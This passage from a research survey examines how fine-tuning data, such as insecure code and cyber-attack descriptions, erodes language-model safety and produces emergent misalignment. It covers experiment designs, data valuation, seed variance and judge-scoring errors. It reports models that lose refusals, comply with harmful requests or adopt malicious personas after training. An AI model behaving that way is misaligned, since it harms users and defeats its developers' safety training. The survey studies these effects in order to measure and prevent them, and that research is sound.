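In their experiments with insecure code, there is one case where the label clearly predicts damage better than individual examples do. They took the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programming answers from the original experiments on emergent misalignment and tested whether the insecure ones had gradients more like those of the malicious answers that training on insecure code leads to. They measured the probability that a random insecure example scores higher on this similarity than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. Before any training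 on insecure code, it was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 0.43 for Mistral Small 24B. The score barely separated the two datasets, although earlier experiments had shown that only the insecure one causes broad misalignment. Knowing which answers were insecure would have given a much better forecast. However, that label describes a flaw in the answers, and both datasets would have the same topic label, "programming".

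After training on insecure code, the probability rose to 0.60 for Qwen and 0.87 for Mistral. Gradients may therefore help trace misalignment to its source after it has happened, which is less useful to someone choosing data.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect datasets of 1,000 examples and rate how consistently and how broadly each would push a model towards bad behaviour. They combined these ratings with two base rates to forecast the effects of fine-tuning on stronger models and new datasets. The forecasts ranked a harmful outcome above a harmless one 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model that read 100 examples and guessed. Adding these dataset-level signals to a classifier that checks examples one by one also helped it find the damaging ones.

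This is evidence that context matters, but it doesn't show that topic labels do. In this study, the dataset affected the outcome more than the model or the type of bad behaviour did, but the researchers had deliberately written flaws into many of the datasets. The benefit for real data is also uncertain. When Chen and colleagues used these signals to filter a public dataset of conversations, they usually got better results on multiple-choice questions but saw little advantage in an audit of open-ended behaviour.

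### Do scores carry over to other models?

A company could save a lot of computing if it could score its data with a small model and use the results for a large one. He et al. tried this with the Alpaca examples they had selected using Llama-2-7B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that other models fully answered after training on these examples.

| Model trained | Random | Chosen by activations | Chosen by gradients |
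|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9 | 57.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2 | 49.3 | 48.8 |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones on every model, but the gap was smaller on Gemma (15 points) than on the original model (58 points). Gemma's fine-tuning also used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

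SQSD scores transferred similarly between models. With scores from Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful answers fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama's rate was still 28.0% with the lowest-scoring group, compared with 4.7% when Wang and colleagues used Llama's own scores. Scores from another model were therefore good at identifying dangerous examples but much worse at identifying safe ones. Reddy and colleagues used scores to remove the worst examples and kept the rest. Their scores came from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, yet filtering with them also made Llama and Olmo models more resistant to attack.

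Scores for emergent misalignment carry over between models less reliably. When Reddy and colleagues compared the training data with malicious answers from the misaligned Qwen instead of Mistral's own, Mistral's gradients still separated insecure from secure code, with a probability of 0.83. When they used Qwen's gradients with Mistral's answers, the probability fell to 0.25, well below chance, which means the scores tended to rank the secure code as more dangerous.

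## How should an experiment isolate the effect of one category?

To measure how much malware examples contribute to a model's loss of safety, a researcher needs two training sets that differ in those examples and in as little else as possible. There are at least four ways to build that pair, and the same category can look almost harmless in one design and very damaging in another.

### Four designs and the questions they answer

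In these formulas, D is the safety degradation after training on the dataset in brackets. "All" is a dataset containing every category, "base" is a set of neutral examples, c is the category under study, and k is another category.

| Design | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | D(all) − D(all without c) | How much safer would this dataset be without c? |
| Add-one-in | D(base + c) − D(base) | How much damage does c do without the other categories? |
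| Replacement by a matched control, c* | D(all) − D(all with c* in place of c) | How much damage comes from the one property that differs between c and c*? |
| Factorial | [D(c, attack) − D(c, defence)] − [D(k, attack) − D(k, defence)] | Does the framing matter more for c than for k? |

Both models in a comparison start as copies of the same original, so the original's safety score cancels out. Researchers can subtract one model's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from the other's.

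Leave-one-out suits a company considering deleting part of an existing dataset, while add-one-in suits one deciding whether to accept a new kind of data. Both test a category with its usual format, length and tone, so they can show that malware data made a model less safe, but not which property of the data was responsible.

A matched control, c*, helps identify which property of the data degrades safety. If c* has the same malware requests with safe answers, as do the controls for most of the datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, the comparison measures the effect of the harmful answers. If c* has equally long step-by-step answers about setting up a printer, the comparison measures the effect of describing attacks at all.

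An experiment can match its datasets very closely. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues made four versions of a dataset with differently worded requests and identical answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each for 250 steps. Before training, the model refused 6% of the requests in one version and 88% in another. After training on those two versions, the models' answers to dangerous requests differed in harmfulness by 0.96 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither the answers nor the amount of training can explain that gap, though the researchers used only one seed.

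In cyber security, ElZemity and colleagues came closest when they reworded a dataset to include warnings. They reworded all eight categories at once, so we can't tell from the result what any one of them contributed. Rewording the malware pairs and leaving the other seven categories unchanged would have measured the effect of the original wording within malware.

A factorial design trains a separate model on every combination of two or more properties. Here is an invented example with two topics and two framings, in percentage points of degradation:

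| Topic | Attack instructions | Defensive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 50 | 10 |
| Phishing | 30 | 10 |

Averaged over both framings, malware does 10 points more damage than phishing (30 versus 20), but the entire difference comes from the attack instructions. Switching from defensive advice to attack instructions adds 40 points for malware and 20 for phishing, so the interaction in the formula is 20 points. A researcher who compared only defensive datasets would conclude that the topic made no difference.

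Li and colleagues put the content of three datasets into both advice and code form. This partial factorial design crossed content with format but left out the purpose of the requests.

### Removing a category also shortens training

Removing a category from the training data also shortens training if the number of epochs stays the same. ElZemity and colleagues trained on CyberLLMInstruct, the dataset of 54,928 attack descriptions, for three epochs in batches of 16, which takes about 10,299 steps. Malware makes up 35% of the data, so removing it would leave about 35,703 examples and reduce training to about 6,694 steps. If the resulting model were safer, the reason could be either the missing malware examples or the shorter training.

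This also biases the ranking toward larger categories. Injection attacks make up 3% of the data, so removing them cuts only about 1,648 examples and 309 training steps. Even if every example did the same damage, malware would probably look like the worst category because it has nearly twelve times as many examples as injection attacks.

There are three obvious repairs, which the table compares with the simple removal.

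| Training set | Examples | Steps | Passes through each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight categories | 54,928 | 10,299 | 3 |
| Malware removed | 35,703 | 6,694 | 3 |
| Malware removed, neutral data added | 54,928 | 10,299 | 3 |
| Malware removed, number of steps fixed | 35,703 | 10,299 | 4.6 |
| Every category cut to 1,648 examples | 13,184 | 2,472 | 3 |
| Every category cut to 1,648, malware removed | 11,536 | 2,163 | 3 |

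Replacing the removed malware examples with neutral data keeps the dataset size, the number of training steps and the model's exposure to the other seven categories the same. However, neutral data is hard to find. Everyday instruction data such as Alpaca can itself damage safety, which would make malware look less harmful than it is. Data containing refusals would make the model safer, so malware would look more harmful than it is. Repeating the experiment with a different replacement dataset would show how much the result depends on this choice.

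Fixing the number of steps needs no extra data, but the model then trains on each remaining example 4.6 times instead of three. If phishing examples also damage safety, the extra passes could make up for the missing malware examples. Extra passes had a large effect when GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the obedient-identity examples.

Cutting every category to the size of the smallest gives the fairest ranking, because each removal then takes out the same number of examples and training steps. Adding neutral data after each removal would also keep the total number of examples and steps constant. But cutting the categories discards 76% of the dataset and measures only the damage each category does per example. A mild category could still do the most damage in the original dataset if it is large enough. The result may also depend on which 1,648 malware examples the researcher draws. The researcher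 can check this because there are enough malware examples for eleven separate samples.

Published studies have equalised training in other ways. Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600 examples from each dataset for 200 steps, so the number of passes was also equal. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run when the training error fell to 1.3. That makes the models about equally good at predicting their training data, but a model may need many more steps to reach that point on one dataset than on another.

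Two datasets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. If malware answers are three times as long as phishing answers, the malware dataset has three times as many answer tokens to train on. Researchers should match answer lengths too, or at least report them.

### An experiment with removals of different sizes

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) includes a category-removal experiment in which unequal removals complicate the conclusion. The paper describes a system for repairing models that fine-tuning has made less safe. A hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, uses a fine-tuned model's activations to produce a small safety network for it. The safety network runs alongside the model and sends harmful requests to a refusal.

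Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different harmless dataset. They then removed one category of datasets at a time, retrained the hypernetwork, and used it to repair four other fine-tuned models. The table shows how often the repaired models gave harmful answers across 700 requests.

| Category removed | Datasets left | Harmful answers |
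|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 16 | 0.05% |
| Maths and code | 15 | 0.08% |
| Question answering and reading | 15 | 0.15% |
| Instruction-following | 12 | 4.88% |

The experiment removed instruction-following data from the repair system, not from the models that needed repair, so it doesn't show that such data damages safety. It suggests that the repair system needs examples of models trained on instruction-following data to repair other models well.

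Even that conclusion is uncertain because the removals differ in size. Removing instruction-following eliminated six of the 18 datasets, while each of the other removals eliminated two or three. In a separate test, Aliev and colleagues found that the system tolerated the loss of up to four datasets but got much worse beyond that. Losing any six might therefore have caused much of the rise. Removing six datasets from the other categories would test this.

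The differences between the other three categories are tiny. A rise from 0.05% to 0.15% is about three more harmful answers out of 2,800.

### When two categories do the same damage

Leave-one-out and add-one-in can disagree even when the categories are the same size. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time after training on a neutral base. Adding either malware or phishing data raises the rate to 60%, and adding both raises it to 65%. Each category's measured effect is then 55 percentage points under add-one-in but only 5 under leave-one-out. These numbers are invented, but such overlap is plausible because small amounts of harmful data can cause most of the possible damage.

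| Measure | Malware | Phishing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 65 − 60 = 5 | 65 − 60 = 5 | 10 |
| Add-one-in | 60 − 5 = 55 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 110 |
| Shapley average | (55 + 5) / 2 = 30 | (55 + 5) / 2 = 30 | 60 |

Both categories together raised the rate by 60 points. The leave-one-out effects add up to far less than that and the add-one-in effects to far more, though both are correct. Deleting the malware data would lower the rate by only 5 points, because the phishing data alone raises it almost as much as both categories together. But it would be badly wrong to conclude that malware data is fairly safe.

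*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model of learning. If several examples provide the same information and any one is enough, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, however important they are as a group. In a toy dataset in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only the example with no others like it has a value above zero.

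The Shapley average comes from a 1953 method for dividing the gains from cooperation fairly. A category's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the rate of harmful answers when it is added to the training data, taken over every order in which the categories could be added one at a time. In the example, malware adds 55 points in the half of the orders where it comes first and 5 points in the half where it follows phishing, so its average is 30.

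With n categories, the value of category c is

φ(c) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ D(S + c) − D(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other categories, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of categories in S. D(S) is the degradation after training on the base plus the categories in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the categories in S come before c. With three categories, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets that contain one other category, and 1/3 when S contains both.

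Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this method to training data. They showed that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only one that meets three conditions:

- Data that never changes the result gets a value of zero.
- Two sources that always contribute equally get equal values.
- If the total score is a sum of separate scores, a source's value is the sum of its values on those scores.

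The last condition is useful here because it lets researchers calculate a training category's value on each test category and add up the results. Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data, using patient records from 22 British health centres. The records from one centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, meaning they tended to make the predictions worse. In a safety experiment that measures harm, a category with a negative value would tend to protect the model, as refusals often do.

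A serious weakness of the Shapley average is that it can't distinguish categories whose effects overlap from categories whose effects reinforce each other. Suppose that neither malware nor phishing alone raises the rate above 5%, perhaps because each is too small a dose, but both together raise it to 65%. Each category's Shapley value is again 30. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar point with two identical models, which each get half the credit even though removing either one alone would change nothing.

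The values also depend on how finely researchers divide the data, even when the data themselves stay the same. If researchers split malware in the original example into ransomware and spyware, and either one alone does as much damage as all the malware did, the Shapley value of phishing falls from 30 to about 22. The two malware categories get about 19 each.

Another problem is the amount of training, because an exact calculation requires training on every combination of categories. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) does this for five data sources, which takes 32 combinations. Eight cyber categories would take 256, not counting repeat runs.

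Researchers can instead estimate the average from a random sample of orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 orders and reuses results when a combination recurs. With eight categories, 64 orders would still require about 190 different combinations, so this reduces the work only slightly. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the scores of combinations from models trained on single sources. This method relies on the mathematics of preference optimisation, so it may not work for supervised fine-tuning.

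A Shapley value looks more precise than it is if each combination of categories is trained only once. In *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, leave-one-out and the exact Shapley calculation both gave one source a value of 0.0002, but neither method tests whether that differs from zero. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposes giving every combination equal weight, which makes rankings more stable when training results are noisy. With only two categories, equal weighting gives the same values as the Shapley average.

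For most purposes, it is more informative to report the separate results and the interaction between each pair of categories:

interaction = D(both) − D(malware) − D(phishing) + D(base)

In the overlap example this is 65 − 60 − 60 + 5 = −50, and in the example where the categories do damage only in combination it is 65 − 5 − 5 + 5 = +60. A negative result suggests that the categories overlap, and a positive one suggests that they increase each other's damage. Testing all pairs of eight categories takes 37 training sets: the base, eight single categories and 28 pairs.

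### What full control over the data makes possible

Real datasets rarely differ in only one property. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating their own data in grids. Each example has one domain (its topic) and one task (what the user wants done).

One grid of ordinary-language datasets crosses three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts, and each prompt has a good and a bad answer. The researchers trained a separate model on the bad answers in each combination, then tested every model on all 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more evenly across domains than across tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring was more misaligned on tutoring prompts in every domain than one trained on bad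 critiques.

This grid is close to what a study of cyber data would need, but its bad answers are not quite equally bad across tasks. Too few generated summaries met the standard for misalignment, so the researchers relaxed it for that task. If summarisation data had a milder effect than advice data, the difference could come from the selected answers rather than the task.

Their synthetic grid removes this kind of problem by removing meaning altogether. It works as follows:

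1. The researchers create 64 hidden "steps", which play the role of ideas. Each has its own small grammar that generates short strings of tokens, much as one idea can have several wordings.
2. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities of moving from one to another. A prompt is a random walk of three to six steps through the domain, with a marker for the task at the front.
3. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk. Every rule has two variants, such as "give the last step" and "give the first step". The researchers call one variant aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful.
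4. They train a small GPT-2 model from scratch on both variants, then on the aligned answers only. Finally, they train it on misaligned answers from one domain and task, and measure how much more often it gives the misaligned variant elsewhere.

The final training lasted eight steps with batches of 16, so it used exactly 128 examples. The researchers also controlled how similar the other domains and tasks were to those used in training. They tested domains with similarities of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09, and tasks with similarities of 0.78, 0.60 and 0.33, where 1 means identical. Misalignment spread further when the domain or task was more similar, but task similarity had the stronger effect.

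In a smaller version with five domains and six tasks, training on one task in one domain raised misaligned answers to that task by 84 to 93 points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. Misaligned answers to another task hardly rose in any domain.

Askin and colleagues could also change the pre-training data, which would be far too expensive with a large model. They raised its share of misaligned answers from 32.5% to 100%. The later spread of misalignment to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well, although that comparison covered only six tasks.

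A model's prior knowledge may confound comparisons between categories of cyber data. If that knowledge covers phishing emails much better than zero-day exploits, phishing examples might cause wider damage for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore test the original model's knowledge of each category before fine-tuning it.

The synthetic grid may be most useful for testing experimental designs. Researchers can build in an overlap between categories and check whether a design detects it before spending money on larger models. The grid can't show whether malware data is worse than phishing data, because its "misaligned" answers contain no malice or danger.

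### Examples with wrong labels or several labels

All these designs depend on the category labels, which are often unreliable. ElZemity and colleagues used a partly automatic process to assign one label to each example in CyberLLMInstruct, and people reviewed only a sample.

Wrong labels usually make categories look more alike. Suppose that two categories are the same size, damage rises in proportion to the number of examples, and a share e of each category really belongs to the other. Then

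measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

If 20% of the examples in each of two categories belong in the other, a true difference of 20 points between the categories shrinks to 12, assuming damage rises in proportion to the number of damaging examples. Damage can rise much faster than that, as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, so a mild category with 10% of its examples from a very damaging one could look almost as bad as the damaging one.

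Having two people label a sample independently would show how reliable the labels are, but simple agreement can be misleading. With the dataset's present proportions, two people who picked labels at random would agree about 22% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 80% would give a kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

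Examples that belong to more than one category also make it hard to isolate the effect of one. If a phishing email that delivers malware is labeled only as phishing, removing the malware category leaves some malware in the data. If researchers instead remove everything that involves malware, they remove some phishing too.

An experiment comparing malware and phishing data should sort the examples into three groups (malware only, phishing only and both) and test each group separately with the same number of examples. Dropping the examples that involve both would make the comparison cleaner, but the results might not apply to real phishing data, because much phishing delivers malware.

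Labels can even change within a paper. Aliev and colleagues list 18 datasets, only two of them with a maths or code label, yet they removed three as "maths and code". None of the 18 has a dialogue label, so the two datasets removed as "dialogue and chat" must have had a different label in the list. Identifying every removed example, or at least every removed dataset, would avoid this confusion.

### A protocol for the eight cyber categories

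The following experiment would fairly compare the categories in CyberLLMInstruct. It uses small training sets so that the damage stays below its maximum and many runs are feasible.

1. **Check the labels.** Two people independently label a sample from each category without seeing the original labels. They record every type of attack that applies, and whether the text would mainly help an attacker or a defender. The main comparison uses attack descriptions with a single type, and mixed examples form a separate test.
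2. **Write matched answers.** One language model writes two answers to each request, an attack description and a safe answer of similar length and format. Using the same model for both keeps its writing style from becoming a difference between them.
3. **Fix the amount of training.** Every training set has 1,600 examples, and every run lasts three epochs with batches of 16, which makes 300 steps. The base set consists of harmless technical questions. Cyber examples replace base examples instead of adding to them.
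4. **Find a useful dose.** Train on 50, 100, 200 and 400 attack descriptions from each category. With the base set, this makes 33 training sets. Choose a dose at which most categories do measurable damage and none is close to the ceiling. The steps below assume that this is 100.
5. **Test the answers and the topic separately.** Train on 100 safe answers from each category, which adds eight training sets. Together with the attack descriptions, they form a factorial design of eight topics and two kinds of answer.
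6. **Test for overlap.** Train on all 28 pairs, with 100 attack descriptions from each category. Compare each pair with 200 from either category alone, since a pair might do more damage simply because it contains twice as many attack descriptions.
7. **Test removal.** Train on all eight categories together, then remove each in turn and refill the gap from the base set. This takes nine training sets with 100 examples per category. Another nine should follow the original proportions, for example with 280 malware examples and 200 phishing examples out of 800. If 800 attack descriptions bring the damage close to its ceiling, use fewer in both versions.
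8. **Test every model in the same way.** Use equal numbers of harmful requests about each of the eight attack types, along with requests about other harms and innocent questions that can reveal emergent misalignment. Ask some of them in a code format. Report refusal loss and emergent misalignment separately, and check that the models still give coherent answers.
9. **Repeat the experiment.** Use new samples of examples and new seeds, on at least two models. The number of repeats depends on how much the results vary by chance. Choose the main measure and the rule for ranking categories before looking at the results.

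The protocol needs 87 training sets and 26,100 training steps for each model and repeat. That is only about two and a half times as many steps as a single three-epoch run on the full dataset, though testing the 87 resulting models would add a good deal of work.

Adding one category at a time would show which does the most damage per example. Removing one at a time from data in its original proportions would show which a company should delete first, and that could easily be a different category. If malware examples did more damage than phishing examples when paired with attack descriptions but not when paired with safe answers, topic alone would not explain the difference. If malware did more damage at 100 examples but phishing did more at 400, the researchers should report both results instead of a single ranking.

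## How can chance and poor measurement produce a false ranking?

Suppose a researcher trains one model on malware text and another on phishing text, and the malware-trained model then complies with harmful test requests 5 percentage points more often. That gap could come entirely from random choices during training, the particular requests in the test, or a judge model that scored nonsense as harmful. Each of these has changed a safety score by more than 5 points in published experiments.

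### The same training data, five times over

To see how much chance matters, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of harmless instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They saved each model after every pass through the data. Including the runs on self-generated answers, they had 150 fine-tuned models. They tested each one on 440 unsafe requests, and its harm score was the share it fulfilled.

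Training on the original answers raised the score substantially in every case, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the random seed, but the size of the rise does. In the most extreme case, Llama scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through Dolly, depending on the seed. Two researchers who each ran this experiment once could have reported results 9 points apart.

The seed doesn't explain that whole range, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. With 440 requests, this randomness alone could typically shift the score by up to 2 points. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score also varied, generally more than the original model's did. One fine-tuned Llama, asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user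 in one answer and called the students an enemy in the other.

On average, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. Benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, which is another reason not to compare categories across papers. Setting the temperature to zero everywhere would remove some noise, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study.

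Emergent misalignment also varies by seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds. Insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned than secure code did with the first seed, and five with the second. Part of that change comes from the cut-off for significance, since a difference of 0.99 on their ten-point scale was not significant in one model but 1.02 was significant in another.

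Dubiński and colleagues found an even wider spread. They trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play. They asked nine of the resulting models, which differed only in their random seed, for their names under a system prompt that told them to be funny when role-playing. The rate of "Hitler" answers ranged from 0% to 90% across the models.

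### How many training runs does a ranking need?

A standard formula gives the number of runs per category needed to detect a real gap between two categories:

runs = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gap. The value z₁ controls how often chance alone produces a "significant" gap, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z₂ controls the power, the probability of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80%.

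Fraser and colleagues' most extreme range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.03 is a reasonable working figure. To detect a gap of 0.05, a researcher needs 2 × 2.8² × 0.03² / 0.05² = 5.6, which rounds up to six runs per category. This formula assumes the standard deviation is already known, and estimating it from the same few runs raises the number to about seven.

Using fewer runs also exaggerates the gaps that researchers find. With two runs per category, a measured gap has to reach about 5.9 points to count as significant, so a study that detects a true gap of 5 points will overstate it.

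Comparing eight categories creates a further problem, because they form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If all eight did exactly the same damage, a 5% test on every pair would still produce 1.4 false differences on average. The chance of at least one is about 50%. (It would be 76% if the tests were independent, but each category appears in seven pairs.)

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each pair must then be significant at the 0.18% level, which raises z₁ to about 3.12. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, sorts the results from strongest to weakest and tests the first at 5%/28, the second at 5%/27 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

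The table shows the runs needed per category for 80% power on any one comparison, with the Bonferroni correction where there are several.

| Comparisons | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 6 | 23 |
| Each of eight categories against a neutral base set | 10 | 37 |
| All 28 pairs | 12 | 46 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A full ranking of the eight cyber categories would take 96 runs to detect gaps of 5 points and 368 to detect gaps of 2.5. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether malware is worse than phishing can avoid most of these runs by choosing that pair before looking at the results.

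These numbers are not unusually pessimistic. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs that differed only in their seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of ability. The first and third scores differ by only 0.2 points, so running just those two seeds would have hidden almost all of the variation. From the spread across all three runs, the researchers estimate that they would need about 11 runs per condition to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

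### Uncertainty from the test questions

More training runs reduce only one kind of uncertainty. The requests in a test are a small sample of what users might ask, and a different sample might favour a different category. If a model fulfils a share p of n unrelated requests, the standard error from this source is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 440 requests and a rate of 75%, this is about 2 points.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) points out that repeated runs on the same questions can't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Fraser and colleagues used the same 440 requests every time, so their ranges leave it out. Domingues and colleagues included it by resampling the test questions to calculate confidence intervals, but they trained each model only once on each dataset. They warn that their narrow interval for Gemma-3-12B's average shift, 0.213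 to 0.225, leaves out the variation between seeds.

Suppose training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the choice of 440 requests adds a standard error of 2. A single run has a total standard error of √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points. Using ten times as many requests lowers it only to 3.1, while averaging six runs on the original requests lowers it to 2.3.

Comparing two models request by request reduces the error without more testing, because the same requests tend to be easy or hard for both. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a difference between two models' separate averages must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each can lower that threshold to 2 to 4 points. Safety tests may not benefit as much, since his examples come from tests of ability.

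Standard errors are also too small when an analysis treats related questions as independent. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Safety tests often have the same structure. Pandey and colleagues, for example, tested each model with three attacks on each of 80 requests, and those 240 attacks provide less information than 240 separate requests would.

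*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A study of data categories could extend this by drawing two separate training sets from malware alone and treating them as different categories. If models trained on the two malware sets differ as much as models trained on malware and phishing do, the ranking is little evidence that one category is more harmful than the other.

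### Nonsense that counts as harm

Fine-tuning can make a model write less sensible answers, which a judge may misread. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard rated harmful for each task, using the version of each model that was most accurate at that task.

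| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

A scoring error probably accounts for much of the apparent damage from multiple-choice science, which looks like by far the most dangerous data for both Qwen models. The models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard rated many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

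A model can also appear safer because it is less capable. If a judge counts only usable help as harmful, a model that writes broken malware will score as safer than one that writes working malware, even if both comply with requests equally often. A judge that checks only for compliance can overstate harm, because it ignores how harmful the answer is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One produced a string of abuse and the other a harmless remark about the economy, but the evaluator counted both as fulfilling the request.

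According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a judge asked whether a text endorses harm may mark gibberish as misaligned, so researchers need to exclude answers below a minimum level of coherence. But the remaining answers may be unrepresentative. In Domingues and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points on average. If its most malicious answers also tended to be the most garbled, excluding them made the data look safer than it was.

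The choice of requests can change the direction of the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Llama 8B on four sets of requests. After training on school maths, it was less harmful than the original model on one set and more harmful on another. The choice of outcome also matters. As Llama 1B trained longer on everyday instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer answers as harmful, but a second evaluator found more compliance overall.

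The point at which training stops can also affect the ranking. In most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Emergent misalignment tends to appear late, as it did in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-code skill after 8 of 40 steps but was not yet measurably misaligned.

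### One set of answers, several rates

The scoring rule can change a result even when the answers stay the same. In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and researchers count scores below 30 as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored answers from a model trained on legal data. Under the usual rule, 26.9% of the answers were misaligned, but the figure rose to 42.0% when a score of exactly 30 counted too.

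The judge had scored many answers exactly 30. Averaging all the scores it might have given, weighted by their probabilities, avoids this clustering and produced a rate of 32.7% under either rule.

Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one of scatological answers. They then scored the same model outputs with two judges.

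| Training data | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-5 mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular preferences | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| Scatological answers | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The preferences ranked first under both judges. But if one paper had scored the preferences with GPT-4o mini (3.7%) and another had scored the scatological answers with GPT-5 mini (5.2%), a reader comparing the two papers would have ranked the scatological answers higher.

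Even the order within each column is uncertain. With the weighted scores, the two rates were 5.9% (54 of 918 coherent answers) and 4.5% (47 of 1,039). That gap would not be statistically significant even if every answer were independent, and the answers all came from only eight questions.

Some findings hold when the threshold changes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) re-scored 75 training runs at five thresholds between 20 and 40. The direction of the effect stayed the same in at least 96% of runs, although its average size grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), the pattern of differences before and after fine-tuning was also broadly the same at thresholds from 50 to 90.

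A ranking of categories is more sensitive to the choice of threshold than a before-and-after comparison is. Suppose that after training on category A, 4% of answers score below 20 and the rest score above 40. After training on category B, 1% score below 20 and another 9% score between 20 and 40. With a threshold of 20, A looks worse, at 4% against 1%. With a threshold of 40, B looks worse, at 10% against 4%. Both categories did damage at either threshold, but their order depends on whether a few very bad answers are worse than many mildly bad ones.

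According to Domingues and colleagues, Dickson (2025) found that the measured rate of emergent misalignment is also highly sensitive to the required answer format. A judge may mistake an overlearned habit for misalignment, for example when a model trained to write database queries answers a personal question with a query.

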